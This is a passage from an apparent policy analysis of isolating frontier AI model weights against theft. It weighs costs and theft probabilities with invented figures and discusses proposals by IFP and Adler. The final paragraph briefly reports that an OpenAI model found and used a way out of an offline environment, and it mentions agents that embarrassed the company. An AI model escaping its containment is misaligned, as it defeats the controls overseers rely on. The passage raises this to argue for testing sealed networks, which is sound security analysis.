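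**One company or all of them.** Adler's doubt about a company acting alone holds up when put into numbers. Suppose that three developers have equally capable models, that a foreign state has a 20 per cent chance of stealing each one in a given year, and that isolation cuts the chance to 5 per cent. If the thefts are independent, the chance that the state gets at least one of the models is:

| Developers that isolate their weights | Chance that at least one model is stolen |
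|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| One | 39% |
| Two | 28% |
| All three | 14% |

The inputs are invented, but the pattern does not depend much on them. The first company to isolate its weights bears the whole cost but removes only a fifth of the risk that the state obtains such a model. In practice it would remove less, because the thieves would target the other two companies instead.

IFP also argues that companies underinvest in security because they suffer only a fraction of the harm from a theft, and because those that spend heavily fall behind rivals that don't. Suppose isolation costs a company $2 billion a year, counting lost time, and lowers its risk of theft by 15 percentage points. Isolation pays for itself if a theft would cost the company more than about $13 billion. If the company would bear only a fifth of the total harm, it would have no financial reason to isolate until that total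 passed about $67 billion, although society would gain from isolation at $13 billion. A common rule for all leading developers would address both problems better than a voluntary standard.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is a partial counterexample, since it accepted delays that no law appears to have required. But it accepted them after its own agents had embarrassed it in public. A theft of weights that stayed out of the news might create no such pressure, and the company might not find out about it.

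IFP responds to concerns about cost by proposing that the country develop the tools and sites now and decide later whether to use them. It argues that having this option does not in itself slow AI development. That is a fair point about research and construction, since a developer can buy shielded racks and design a secure building while its researchers carry on as before. Deciding later would also avoid burdening work on models that turn out not to need the protection.

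A closed zone is hard to test if nobody works in it. Livermore's transfer service and Sandia's repaired network improved after years of complaints from people who needed them every day. OpenAI discovered a way out of its offline environment only when a model used it. A developer that plans to move its most valuable model into a sealed network within six months of deciding to do so would do better to train a smaller model there first, with researchers working to real deadlines, and accept some delay before it has to.
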